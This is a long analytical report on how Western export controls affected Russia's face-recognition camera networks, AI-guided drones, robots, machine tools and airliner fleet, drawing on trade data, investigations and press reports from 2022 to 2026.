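The facial recognition suppliers began relying on American chips before the export controls, and Reuters did not suggest that Nvidia or Intel had broken them. Nvidia described its work with the two Russian firms as brief and said it ended before February 2022. Masri found at least 129 shipments of Nvidia products that reached Russia through third parties between April and October 2022, and at least 57 of them included GPUs. Intel products worth at least $457 million arrived in the same months. The customs records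 don't show whether any of these chips went into a police server.

Western governments also sanctioned some of the suppliers. The EU and the United Kingdom listed Synesis in December 2020 for its part in the repression in Belarus, and the United States followed after the invasion of Ukraine. The EU listed NtechLab in July 2023 because Moscow's police had used face recognition against protesters, journalists and men avoiding the draft.

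NtechLab's founders had also resigned and left Russia between late 2021 and early 2022, after failing to persuade management and investors to end its Russian operations, according to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*. Yet three months after the EU's listing, NtechLab's chief executive announced that its system was running in 60 Russian regions, up from five in 2021. The company may have lost foreign customers because of the listing, but the listing couldn't stop Russian authorities from buying software that NtechLab had already written.

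### Growth since 2022

The table gives the main dated figures for cameras available to the authorities. The 2017 figures come from the Moscow authorities, and the October 2022 figures come from Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow government plans to spend over €374m on video surveillance* (2022). Most of the figures for mid-2023 to 2024 come from Troitskiy's report for the human rights group Memorial, *On New Methods, Regulations, and Technologies for Surveillance of Foreign Citizens*. The 2025 figures come from *russia Is Deploying a Network of Total Surveillance* (2025), published by the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. An executive of the camera company RVi Group gave the 2026 figure for Moscow in Regions.ru's *Нейросети наблюдают за парками и музеями* (2026).

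| Date | Moscow | All of Russia | With face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 160,000 | | over 3,000 of Moscow's |
| October 2022 | 213,000 | | |
| Mid-2023 | 225,000 | | nearly all of Moscow's |
| November 2023 | | 1.2 million | |
| March 2024 | | 1 million | a third of Russia's |
| October 2025 | | over 1 million | a third of Russia's |
| August 2026 | over 287,000 | | |

The number of cameras in Moscow rose by about 10,000 a year between 2017 and October 2022 and by about 19,000 a year from then until August 2026, so the network grew almost twice as fast after the export controls as before them. The newest figure may include private cameras that the older ones left out, which would exaggerate the change, but there is no sign of a slowdown.

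The national figures are much less reliable. They hardly change between 2023 and 2025, although the state-controlled telecoms company Rostelecom installed more than 414,000 cameras in the first nine months of 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Russia spends $1B on video surveillance purchases*. Some of those must have replaced old cameras or gone to customers outside the official count. Troitskiy notes that regional government websites listed over half a million cameras with face recognition in 2023, well above the third of a million implied by the digital minister's statement a year later. Nobody audits these numbers. A much larger estimate, which includes cameras owned by shops and private individuals, is 18.6 million at the end of 2021, of which 4.8 million could recognise faces.

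The spread across regions is clearer. According to the Ukrainian service, 14 regions used face recognition in 2020 and at least 68 did in September 2025. By NtechLab's own count, reported in www1.ru's *FindFace Multi by NtechLab* (2026), FindFace Multi was running in 77 regions by May 2026. Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said in August 2026 that Sfera, the Moscow metro's system, was working in 60 regions, according to Вести.ru's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*.

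However, a region can count as covered with very few cameras. In August 2026 the mobile operator MegaFon began testing a system in Kyzyl, the capital of Tuva in southern Siberia, with its first 20 cameras, according to CNews. Two weeks later CNews' *Нейросеть NtechLab сделает улицы и парки Республики Тыва безопаснее* (2026) announced that NtechLab's software was in use in the city. By contrast, Rostec's *Domestically-Built AI will Make Streets and Parks in the Penza Region more* (2026) describes connecting 1,600 cameras in the Penza region.

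Even a medium-sized network seems to be useful to the police. Rostec's chief executive, Sergey Chemezov, told Putin that AI had helped find nearly 3,000 criminals and over 120 missing children in 2025 in the Novosibirsk region, where the system covers 1,400 cameras. That would be about two criminals per camera. Sobyanin credited Sfera with more than 30,000 detentions of wanted people over the previous 12 months. Both men had reasons to make the technology look good. Chemezov's company owns part of NtechLab, and Sobyanin was heading the ruling party's list in an election.

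The expansion continued in late 2026. Regions.ru reported in November that the region around Moscow had connected 482 cameras in one week and added more than 11,400 since January. The city news channel Moskva 24 reported that Moscow's biometric system for monitoring migrants was also spreading to 11 regions.

Cameras are probably the easiest part of the system to get from China, and Russian companies now offer their own. In July 2026 CNews reported that Russian cameras with built-in video analysis had been installed in Kursk. In November the company TRASSIR launched four models for state buyers, according to CNews' *TRASSIR представил камеры российского производства для госзаказчиков и «Безопасного города»* (2026). The processors in these Russian cameras are probably still foreign.

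### The plan for five million cameras

The government's attempts to join all these cameras into one national system have gone much less well. The first plans date from before the full-scale invasion. *Обзор с пристрастием* (2021), a comment by the Russian IT firm Korus Consulting, put the cost of a proposed "National Video Surveillance Platform" at 250 billion roubles, including smart cameras. According to ICT.Moscow's *The creation of a unified video surveillance system is being discussed* (2021), these cameras would have recognised incidents themselves and only then sent video to data centres. The government dismissed a similar 97 billion rouble proposal from the emergencies ministry as too expensive.

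In November 2023 the digital ministry proposed a cheaper version. The ministry wanted five million cameras by 2030, with AI analysing all their video, and expected the police to solve 30% more crimes as a result. Meduza's *Russian ministry proposes five-million-camera unified surveillance system* puts the cost of developing the platform at 12 billion roubles ($135 million), which excludes the cost of most of the cameras. Residents would pay for the cameras at the entrances to their apartment blocks, and some other owners would have to pay to install and connect theirs.

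A source at a large IT company told Kommersant that the real cost would be five or six times higher, or 60 to 72 billion roubles, because the state would have to buy and maintain a large amount of computing power. The difference, $540 million to $675 million, would pay for at least 2,000 servers like those that came from India in 2024, nearly twice as many as in that shipment. The source thought separate regional systems would be cheaper.

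The government turned down the 12-billion-rouble version over its cost. By January 2025 the ministry was planning a platform for about 2 billion roubles, according to www1.ru's *Ministry of Digital Development to create a video surveillance platform* (2025). Late that year Troitskiy still described the platform as planned for 2025 and 2026.

The presidential administration had a separate budget of at least 11.2 billion roubles for 2024 to 2026, according to leaked documents that Carlson and colleagues analysed, so the public plan doesn't show all the spending. Part of the money was for a centre that would pick out people of interest from the video. One of its stated purposes was to check individuals for "destructive and/or disloyal behavior". People close to the project told Meduza for *‘These wonderful cameras’* in 2024 that even this budget was barely enough, and that the system would only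 go into operation between 2025 and 2035.

### Money, hardware or administration

Published accounts most often give money as the reason. The Bell's *Russian authorities forced to save money on video surveillance* says the budget deficit made officials look for savings on anything outside the war. But the Russian state's agencies and companies still bought 130.1 billion roubles' worth of video surveillance systems in 2024. The 2 billion roubles for the national platform was about 1.5% of that. The authorities were willing to pay for cameras in particular cities and on the railways, but not for a system to connect them all.

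Administrative problems help to explain why. Only half of the state-funded cameras fed into regional centres in 2023, and the authorities had no general access to private ones. Most cameras had low resolution, and their connection formats varied. Sending all the video to one place would also have required expensive long-distance links. Moscow's IT department had the experience to run a national system and in 2022 planned to upgrade its data centre for that purpose, but the plan did not go ahead. A source told Meduza that the city and the federal government had agreed to stay out of each other's projects.

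The complaints about money could reflect a hardware shortage, since export controls raise the price of computing power, which was the main reason for the higher estimate. If accelerators had cost half as much, the ministry might have got a larger platform approved. However, the government had already balked at the cost of plans from before the controls, and none of the accounts of the later cuts mentions sanctions or missing chips. Money and administration were probably the main limits on the national platform, with chip prices adding to the money problem by an unknown amount.

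The delay may not matter much for repression, because police can circulate a list of wanted people to dozens of regional systems without centralising the video. Sobyanin's account of Sfera suggests they already do this. Full centralisation would mainly help them follow one person across the country or search everybody's movements.

Nobody has measured how much sanctions slowed the network's growth. The share of cameras with face recognition seems to have stayed at about a third between March 2024 and October 2025. This could be because cameras were easy to buy and servers were not, or because the Ukrainian service repeated the Russian minister's figure. Better evidence would come from comparing regions that ordered servers just before February 2022 with those that ordered them just after, or from procurement records showing cancelled orders and higher prices.

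By 2022 Russia also had advantages that a new regime might lack: a working network in the capital, several domestic suppliers and years of experience with the software. A junta without these would have to import the whole system while consolidating power, although it could start, as Moscow did, with a few thousand cameras and a short list of opponents.

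## Imported parts in Russian drones, robots and machine tools

A junta that imported a camera network would probably want drones too, and perhaps robots. Drones crash and their batteries wear out, so they need a steadier supply of parts or replacements than cameras, which can last for years. Russia has lost huge numbers of drones since 2022, under export controls designed to keep these parts from it. It still gets the parts, though it pays more for many of them and relies heavily on China, and the controls have not stopped its drone factories.

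### The common high priority items

The sanctioning states chose the common high priority items largely because they turned up in Russian weapons in Ukraine or because Russia needs them to make such weapons. Each of the 50 categories is a six-digit customs code, and some are very broad. One covers processors and controllers, from washing machine chips to server chips.

The KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, publishes a quarterly tracker of this trade. The table shows what happened in each of the list's six tiers, according to the first *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, April 2026) and the second (Risinger and Hilgenstock, July 2026).

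| Tier | Goods | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Imports well below the prewar level; Hong Kong is the main source |
| 2 | Wireless and satellite navigation equipment, passive components | Suppliers outside China charge less than the world price |
| 3.A | Discrete electronic components, navigation equipment, digital cameras | Small premium overall; India briefly became a large supplier |
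| 3.B | Bearings, optical parts | Probably little decline; Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand replaced Europe |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Significant premium |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools | Imports rose; premium to China near 300% |

### How much still arrives

Like the UN data on AI chips, the trackers rely on what other countries report selling to Russia. The reporting countries account for 97% to 98% of Russia's total imports. But the United Arab Emirates reports nothing, and the institute earlier estimated that about 5% of Russia's high priority items came from there in 2023.

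By this count, imports of the listed goods fell by more than half in value and have not returned to their prewar level, although Russia's arms industry needs far more of them than before. China's share of these imports rose from about 25–30% to 75–85%. Direct sales from the sanctioning countries, which used to make up more than half of the imports, have almost disappeared.

Chip imports fell most steeply. In 2021 Russia bought about $20 million of Tier 1 chips a month from the Netherlands. Purchases jumped to $63 million that December, apparently because Russia was stockpiling before the invasion. Hong Kong later became the largest source, but Risinger and colleagues found that its deliveries hardly made up for the loss of Dutch supplies alone.

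The trackers surely miss some of the trade, and for chips they may miss a lot. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, examined more than 295,000 shipping records from May 2022 to December 2023 for its study *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia*. It found that Chinese companies sent Russia $1.5 billion worth of Tier 1 chips, or about $75 million a month. If Hong Kong was the largest supplier in the official statistics and sold roughly $20 million a month, Hong Kong and mainland China together can't have reported much more than $40 million a month. So the official figures could be missing almost half of these chips, unless the shipping records contain many duplicates or inflated values.

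Sanctioning individual importers helped little, according to the same records. Of the 50 largest Russian buyers, 15 were under sanctions by the time of the study. After being sanctioned, seven of the 15 kept buying from Chinese firms and only two stopped.

Pressure on banks seems to work better. India's monthly sales of Tier 3.A goods to Russia rose from at most $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. Some of this was probably the shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia accelerators, since complete servers are in the same tier. In July the US Treasury had reportedly warned the Indian Banks' Association about payments for such goods. By September monthly sales had fallen to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the threat of secondary sanctions. Malaysia's sales of bearings and similar goods also fell, from $20 million in August 2024 to less than $1 million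 a month for most of 2025.

### What Russia pays

Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate a price premium for each product and month by dividing the price Russia pays by the price other buyers pay and subtracting one. They cap prices at the 90th percentile of world prices so that a few odd records don't distort the result, then average the premiums, giving more weight to products that Russia buys in large numbers. Russia's premium on Chinese goods reached about 300% in 2025, meaning it paid four times as much as China's other customers. Its premium across all suppliers, however, stayed below 50% for most of the war and seems to have declined recently.

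Both results can hold even though China supplies most of the goods, because each premium is measured against a different price. For example, the value of China's ball bearing exports to Russia rose 76% between 2021 and 2024, while the quantity fell 13% (Ma 2025, *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*). The average price therefore doubled (1.76 / 0.87 = 2.02).

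Suppose that a Chinese bearing cost every customer $10 in 2021, and that by 2024 the price had risen 102% for Russia, to $20.20, and 9% for China's other customers, to $10.90. Russia then paid 85% more than the others (20.20 / 10.90 − 1). Suppose also that the average bearing on the world market cost $16, because European and Japanese bearings are more expensive than Chinese ones. Russia's premium over the world price was then only 26% for the same bearing.

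China's prices to Russia are therefore high by Chinese standards but much less so by world standards. For a regime that used to buy from Germany or Japan, the world price is the more useful comparison, as long as the Chinese product is good enough. Quality is hard to judge from trade data, but Russia paid a premium on Chinese goods even in 2021, possibly because its factories ordered better models than China's average customer did. Sanctions may therefore not explain all of the 300%.

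The 9% comes from Korhonen and Simola's *From sanctions to price surges* (2025), a study for the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. According to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025), the study found that prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose 87% for Russia between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for similar Chinese goods sold to other countries. (Ma describes the 9% as the rise in what Russia paid suppliers outside China.) Turkey's prices to Russia for sanctioned goods rose by 25% to 55% compared with its prices elsewhere.

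The Finnish numbers measure how much prices changed, while the KSE tracker's 300% is the price gap in 2025. Russia's prices rose by about 72% relative to those paid by China's other customers (1.87 / 1.09). If Russia was already paying 2.3 times as much as those customers in 2021, that rise would have brought it to four times as much, a gap of 300%. The two studies cover different goods and average them differently, but they may well describe the same development.

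*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), from the French research centre CEPII, gives a much smaller figure, a rise of about 12% in Russia's import prices after the invasion. This average covers all imports, including clothes and washing machines. For high priority items from countries that had not joined the sanctions, the estimate is 122%.

In their appendix, Emlinger and Lefebvre split the 122% rise into two parts. The prices sellers declared on export rose about 45%, and the ratio of the value declared on arrival in Russia to the value declared on export rose about 53%. Multiplying 1.45 by 1.53 gives 2.22, a 122% rise. They attribute the second part to transport and insurance. That seems a lot for chips, which are light and cheap to send by air, so it may also include middlemen's markups. If it does, studies that use only exporters' figures, like the KSE trackers, will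 understate what Russian factories pay.

### Why the estimates of supply differ

Steve Feldstein and Fiona Brauer of the Carnegie Endowment were much gloomier about the controls. In *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls* (2024), they wrote that imports of transistors and microprocessors had dropped steeply in 2022 but then returned to prewar levels. A few months earlier, Simola (2023) had found a large fall in *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products*. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) also found a large fall in *Trade sanctions*, using Russian customs data up to the end of 2023.

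| Study | Goods | Period | Change in imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | High priority items | since 2022 | Value down by more than half |
| Simola | High priority items | first half of 2021 to first half of 2023 | Value down about 40% |
| Egorov and colleagues | All sanctioned products | to the end of 2023 | Down 27% |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | High priority items | 2021 to 2023 | 73% of categories fully replaced by volume |
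| Feldstein and Brauer | Transistors and microprocessors | 2022 to early 2024 | Back to the prewar level |

Much of the disagreement is about data. Simola points out that Russian customs records showed far larger semiconductor imports than other countries' export statistics did. A Dutch or American chip that reaches Russia through a trader in Dubai appears in Russian customs records but not in Emirati statistics. An earlier study that used the Russian records found that imports of critical components were close to their prewar level by the end of 2022, though fewer than half of the goods it counted were under EU sanctions.

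The French result also conflicts less with the trackers than it appears to, because Emlinger and Lefebvre count every product category equally, whether Russia spends $1 million or $500 million on it. Russia could replace 36 of the 50 categories completely and still lose half the total value if the other 14 included the ones it spends the most on. Integrated circuits probably explain much of the difference. In Simola's data, Russia had replaced less than half of its lost imports of processors and controllers by mid-2023.

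Changes in the dollar value of imports can also differ from changes in their volume. Prices of Chinese goods rose, which makes dollar figures overstate the volume of imports, but Russia also switched to cheaper kinds of goods, which has the opposite effect. *Monitoring the Impact of Sanctions on the Russian Economy* (Astrov, Teti and colleagues, 2024) estimated that Russia obtained between 60% and 170% of its 2021 level of high priority items in 2023, mostly from lower-quality suppliers.

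Imports of the listed goods probably fell substantially, but by less than the trackers' figures suggest. Even at the prewar level, imports would have fallen short of Russia's wartime demand. A regime that only wanted to police its own cities would not have that demand, so the same controls would hurt it less.

### Inside an AI-guided drone

An AI-guided drone needs a camera, motors, a battery, navigation and communication equipment, and an onboard computer that can recognise objects. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published a list of parts in the V2U, a small Russian attack drone that searches for and selects targets itself. Hubina (2025) reports in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that the V2U's computer is a Chinese Leetop A203 with an American Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small accelerator for robots and cameras.

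The V2U strike drone's camera sensor comes from Sony in Japan. The motor, the servomotors that move the control surfaces, the speed controllers, the rangefinder, the satellite navigation module and the solid-state drive are all Chinese, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. Parts of the power supply, possibly including the battery, are also Chinese. The drone navigates by comparing live video with stored photographs of the ground, so it can keep flying when Ukraine jams satellite navigation. It can carry up to 3.5 kilograms and fly for up to an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*.

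Russia makes few of these parts itself. In the Lancet-3, an older Russian attack drone, investigators could trace only the power source to a Russian company, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*. The drone's manufacturer, ZALA Aero, says it makes the airframe and camera itself.

Supply continued partly because most of the parts are ordinary. Feldstein and Brauer describe the Orlan-10, a reconnaissance drone whose generator uses a Texas Instruments chip common in heating and air-conditioning systems. Sanctions make heat-tolerant chips hard to get, so Russian factories use ordinary ones and add heat sinks and insulation.

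The parts are also easy to move in the quantities needed. A Shahed-type drone from 2025 contained 38 American components, according to Ukrinform's *Presidential Envoy*. A factory that built 10,000 such drones a month would need 380,000 American parts. Distributors sell small chips on reels of several thousand, so a month's supply might fit in a van.

Higher prices don't do much to stop this either. Suppose a drone costs $50,000 to build, including $2,000 of foreign electronics. At a 300% premium, the electronics cost $8,000 and the drone costs $56,000, which is 12% more.

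Russia has also been replacing Western parts with Chinese ones. Romanenko reports in *Share of Chinese electronics in Shahed drones grows to 65%* (2025) that Chinese parts made up 60–65% of the electronics in a Geran-2, the Russian version of Iran's Shahed, that Ukrainians recovered in May 2025. Counts by country are not entirely reliable. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, listed 29 Chinese parts in a 2025 Shahed, but he thought that the 19 "Swiss" parts and most of the 13 "Russian" ones also came from China. If he is right, there were about 60 Chinese parts in a drone with a little over 100 foreign components.

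The newest drones complicate this trend. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) covers the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5, using drones that Ukraine shot down in August and September 2026. It reports that 76 of the 98 foreign components identified in the Geran-4 were American and only 10 were Chinese. In the Geran-5, 81 of 115 were American. Some of the parts were from late 2025 and early 2026, so Russia wasn't just using up old stocks.

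These counts treat a tiny chip and a jet engine alike, which hides how much China contributes. Both drones have flight computers that a Chinese manufacturer builds specifically for Alabuga, the Russian factory that assembles the drones. The computers arrive with the American chips already installed. Alabuga also assembles engines from Chinese parts. UNITED24 Media's *Unboxing Russia's Geran-4 Drone* identifies that drone's engine as a Chinese Telefly turbojet and mentions a British microcomputer among the electronics.

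Sanctions are harder to enforce on a finished Chinese flight computer than on loose chips. The American manufacturer's chips went to a Chinese electronics company, and the manufacturer may not know that they ended up in a drone. China could stop the delivery of the computer, but the United States can only threaten the companies involved.

The accelerator module may be the exception. In May 2026 Vlasiuk said that American efforts to stop deliveries of AI modules had probably kept Russia from using AI widely in its Shahed drones, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 15, 2026* (2026). Vlasiuk's job is to promote sanctions, so he has an interest in saying they work. But the claim is plausible, because few companies make such modules, Nvidia's are the easiest to program, and a drone that destroys itself also destroys its module.

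Even so, the effect may not last. By October 2026, UNITED24 Media was describing the Geran-4 as able to detect targets at the end of its flight with little or no human input. Chinese companies also sell small boards that can run a simple object detector on live video, though the boards are slower than a Jetson Orin.

A police force can equip its drones more easily than an army can. Most of its drones come back, so each module lasts for many flights, and a drone that only follows a crowd can leave the video processing to a computer on the ground. Police can also buy finished quadcopters. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates this market, suspended its business in Russia in April 2022, but Russian forces have continued to get its drones through dealers.

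### Ground robots and humanoids

The simplest ground robots need similar imported parts to drones. Both sides in Ukraine use small wheeled or tracked vehicles to carry supplies and collect the wounded. Most are remote-controlled. A workshop can weld the frame, and the motors, batteries, radios and cameras are ordinary commercial goods.

Humanoid robots are much more demanding. Each joint needs its own motor, compact gearbox, position sensor and control electronics, so a robot with 30 joints needs 30 sets. The gearboxes must be strong and have almost no play, because a small error at the hip becomes a large one at the foot. Japanese companies long dominated the market for these gearboxes, but Chinese firms now make them in large numbers.

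In November 2025 a Russian company presented AIDOL, which To Vima calls the country's first AI-equipped humanoid robot, at a technology conference in Moscow. It limped onto the stage, tried to wave and fell over, and the organisers ended the demonstration early. A single fall is poor evidence about sanctions, because humanoids from companies with unrestricted access to parts fall over too. But AIDOL's debut does suggest that Russia was only starting out in this field when Chinese manufacturers were already selling humanoids.

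A regime that wanted humanoids would therefore probably buy them complete from China, and would be more dependent than with drones. Russia can replace one Chinese motor in a drone with another, or fit a slower computer and accept worse performance. A humanoid needs joints and batteries that fit that model, as well as the manufacturer's software. If the manufacturer withdrew, the owner could repair some robots with parts from others, but the working fleet would shrink.

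Industrial robots, the mechanical arms used in factories, lie between these cases. Before 2022 Russia bought most of its industrial robots from foreign manufacturers such as Fanuc in Japan, KUKA in Germany and the Swiss-Swedish company ABB. In July 2022 ABB decided to leave Russia, and Russian factories have since turned to Chinese suppliers. Industrial robots are not among the common high priority items, so the KSE trackers don't measure how far Chinese robots have replaced those from earlier suppliers.

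Russia had little to lose from sanctions on industrial robots because it used few of them. Its government counted about 19 per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, when the International Federation of Robotics put the world average at 162. In May 2024 Putin set a target of joining the 25 most automated countries by 2030, which would require a large increase in imports or in output from a domestic industry that hardly exists. Drone factories can run with few robots because people can do most of the assembly by hand.

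### Machine tools

Machine tools make metal parts for engines, gearboxes and guns, and the moulds for plastic parts. In a computer-controlled machine tool, a controller follows a program to move the cutting tool or the workpiece, often to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. One such machine can make parts for thousands of drones, so a country can produce a lot with a few good ones.

Tier 4.B is the only part of the list where Russia's imports have risen since the controls began. Before the war, nearly all of these machines and components came from the sanctioning countries. As arms production grew in 2022 and 2023, Russian buyers turned to China, and the premium they paid rose quickly, settling near 300% in 2025. Risinger and Hilgenstock explain that the premium is high because Russia has almost no other supplier and doesn't buy enough to negotiate.

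Russia probably got more machines, though less precise ones on average. The increase is in dollars, so it does not prove this by itself, but a European machine can cost several times as much as a Chinese one of the same size. In that case, even a large premium would raise the Chinese machine's price only to about the European level. Part of the premium may also reflect orders for more advanced models than China's other customers buy.

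Feldstein and Brauer describe research by the Washington non-profit C4ADS, which found that intermediaries in third countries arranged for South Korean and Chinese resellers to ship used machine tools to Russian defence contractors. Some of the resellers advertised on open websites. New machines came from Taiwan, even though it had joined the export controls. One Russian firm imported more than $20 million worth in 63 shipments, some of them directly to Moscow.

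Machine tools need more servicing from their manufacturer than most drone parts do. Spindles and guide screws wear out, and the machine loses accuracy unless a technician recalibrates it. The controller runs the manufacturer's software, and some functions work only with a licence code. Egorov and colleagues found that Russian firms that had depended on imports from the sanctioning countries produced 14% less through 2023, and competitors didn't make up the loss. The 14% figure covers all kinds of imported inputs, so the share due to machines that lacked service or parts is unknown.

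Some Japanese and German manufacturers also fit their machines with a relocation lock. If a sensor detects that the machine is moved, the controller will not start. To unlock it, the owner must contact the manufacturer, which can check the new location and user before sending a code or a technician. The lock is meant to stop a buyer from passing the machine on to someone who could not have got an export licence.

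The lock works best against the trade in used machines, which have to be moved to reach Russia. But many older machines don't have one, and a skilled technician may be able to replace the controller. The lock also can't shut down a machine that stays where it is, so a new regime would be able to use the machines already in the country's factories until something broke that nobody local could repair.

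Chinese machines only partly remove this dependence. Many have Siemens or Fanuc controllers, so a German or Japanese company can still refuse to support a machine it never sold to Russia. Chinese controllers are available, mostly for simpler machines, but a buyer who chooses them depends on China for the machine, repairs and updates.

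## Aircraft without authorised spare parts in Russia and Iran

Airliners, like machine tools, need their makers' support. Airlines, regulators and flight-tracking websites count airliners constantly, so it is possible to see how long a whole fleet can last without that support. Russia lost it for most of its airliners within a few weeks in 2022, and Iran has largely gone without it since the 1979 revolution.

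### The fleet that Russia kept

*Russia Has Seized 222 Leased Aircraft, Analysis Shows* (Broderick) reports that Russian operators had 1,260 aircraft when the full-scale invasion began, two-thirds of them from Airbus, Boeing and other Western makers. *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), a London judgment that decided which insurers must pay for the lost aircraft, quotes a narrower Russian government count of 1,160 passenger aircraft in April 2022. Airlines leased about 700 of these from abroad, and foreign-made aircraft carried about 95% of traffic.

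The American controls of 24 February 2022 covered most commercial aircraft and their parts. An EU ban took effect two days later and gave leasing companies until 28 March to end their contracts. Airbus stopped supplying parts and support in March, according to *Boeing and Airbus shipments passed on to Russia via India, despite sanctions* (Varon, Matthews and colleagues, 2025). Western companies could not give Russian mechanics technical advice, even orally. On 12 March Bermuda, where many of the leased aircraft were registered, suspended the airworthiness certificates of those operating in Russia.

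Russia responded by banning the export of aircraft, and a law of 14 March let the Russian regulator register foreign-owned aircraft without the owner's consent and certify them itself. Clark (2022), in *Lessors make limited headway with Russian aircraft returns*, counted 515 aircraft owned or managed by Western leasing companies. By 29 March the companies had recovered 79 of them or found them outside Russia, so Russia kept about 85%. A new regime could similarly keep foreign-owned servers on its territory, but not servers it rents abroad.

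The Russian government's plan of June 2022 assumed that at least 70% of the foreign fleet would stay operational until the end of 2025, but that September Putin asked in public, "how long will we fly on them still - one year, two, three?"

### Parts through third countries

In August 2022 an industry source told Reuters that neither China nor Dubai would supply parts to Russian airlines, because every part has its own number and the manufacturer learns who the final buyer is (Cyprus Mail's *Russia starts stripping jetliners for parts as sanctions bite* (2022)).

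That was wrong. Reuters found in customs records that at least $1.2 billion of parts had reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, according to Cyprus Mail's *How Russia keeps its fleet of Western jets in the air* (2023). This is about $1.9 million a year for each of the 541 Western aircraft in the Russian fleet in May 2022, although some of the money went on higher prices. Oleg Panteleev, head of a Moscow aviation think-tank, said that airlines found new suppliers after two or three months, and that after six to nine months there were enough suppliers to bring down prices and delivery times.

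A Ural Airlines Airbus A320 landed in Yekaterinburg on 14 November 2022 and stayed on the ground. Three days later a navigation device from the American company Northrop Grumman arrived for it, and on 24 November the aircraft flew to Moscow. The device dated from 2008 and had been used in other aircraft. Two civil engineering firms in Tajikistan sent Ural Airlines more devices of the same kind.

Yle, which also traced the Nvidia shipments, found that Russia imported at least €1 billion worth of Airbus and Boeing parts through 360 companies between February 2022 and September 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Has Imported 1Bln Euros in Sanctioned Aircraft Parts Since 2022* (2025). Reuters' monthly average is much higher, but it includes parts from all manufacturers, so the difference doesn't show that the trade shrank.

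### Stripping, and trouble with the newest jets

Russian airlines also took parts from their own aircraft. The government advised them to do so in June 2022, and by August Aeroflot, the state-controlled flag carrier, was dismantling a nearly new Airbus A350 and a Russian-made Superjet. It had also taken equipment from a couple of Boeing 737s and A320s. If ten aircraft of one type each lack a different part, stripping one can get the other nine flying. The airlines had aircraft to spare because they had lost most of their foreign routes.

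Stripping aircraft for parts works badly when they all need the same part, as happened with the engines of S7, Russia's largest private airline. By November 2024, two years and nine months after the cut-off, 31 of its 39 A320neo and A321neo jets were grounded, according to The Moscow Times (2024). Sanctions were only part of the reason, because a defect the engine maker had found in the metal of certain parts also grounded many of these jets in other countries. Unlike S7, though, airlines there could send their engines to authorised workshops.

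Older designs have been easier to keep flying. In the summer of 2026, all 42 of the low-cost airline Pobeda's Boeing 737s were flying, while 33 of S7's 104 aircraft were grounded (Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026)). The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) reports that airlines with many newer Western jets had the most trouble getting engines and maintenance. Long-haul jets are also hard to keep flying because there are fewer of them in the world to take parts from. UNITED24 Media's *Sanctions ground over a third of Russia's long-haul passenger planes* reports that Iran now repairs landing gear for Russia, but efforts to get engines repaired there have made little progress.

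The Superjet was supposed to reduce this dependence, but like the Baikal processor, it was a Russian design that depended on foreigners for its most difficult part. Its engine was a joint French and Russian product, and replacing it with a Russian one costs 2.1 to 2.3 billion roubles per aircraft, or about 350 billion roubles for the roughly 160 in operation. In September 2026 Aeroflot warned that the fleet would gradually shrink without a subsidy, according to Meduza's *Aeroflot fears Superjet fleet will shrink without state help replacing engines* (2026). Industry sources also doubted that the factory could make enough engines.

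### Russian aviation in 2026

Kommersant found that 130 of the 673 aircraft (19.3%) at Russia's 11 largest airlines were not flying in the summer of 2026, about twice the normal rate. The Aeroflot group had about a tenth of its aircraft on the ground, compared with 29% for the other airlines combined. Aeroflot's older aircraft explain some of the difference, but the state may also have favoured its own airline group, which received half of a 100 billion rouble subsidy in 2022.

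| Year | Passengers | Technical incidents, January to November |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 111 million | |
| 2022 | 95 million | |
| 2023 | | about 165 |
| 2024 | about 112 million | 208 |
| 2025 | 108.9 million | over 800 |
| 2026 | 70.5 million by August | |

The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from Interfax's *Russian airlines see overall passenger traffic fall 2.5%* (2026) and AEX.RU's *Пассажиропоток российских авиакомпаний снизился за восемь месяцев на 4,3%* (2026). If the 4.3% fall in the first eight months of 2026 continues, Russian airlines will carry about 104 million passengers that year, or 6% fewer than in 2021.

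The decline may have causes other than a shortage of parts. A Russian official blamed closed airports in the south and temporary airspace closures elsewhere, according to Interfax (2026). The airlines' association reported that airlines had filled 89.5% of their seats, which experts called the limit of the system, and that foreign aircraft were retiring quickly (www1.ru (2026)). Aircraft this full suggest that airlines are short of capacity rather than passengers, but closed airports also reduce capacity, so the two causes are hard to separate.

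By October 2026 Russia had asked Vietnam for whole aircraft on a wet lease, in which the owner also provides the crew and maintenance. Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) notes that these would have to be Airbus or Boeing jets, so the Vietnamese airlines would risk secondary sanctions.

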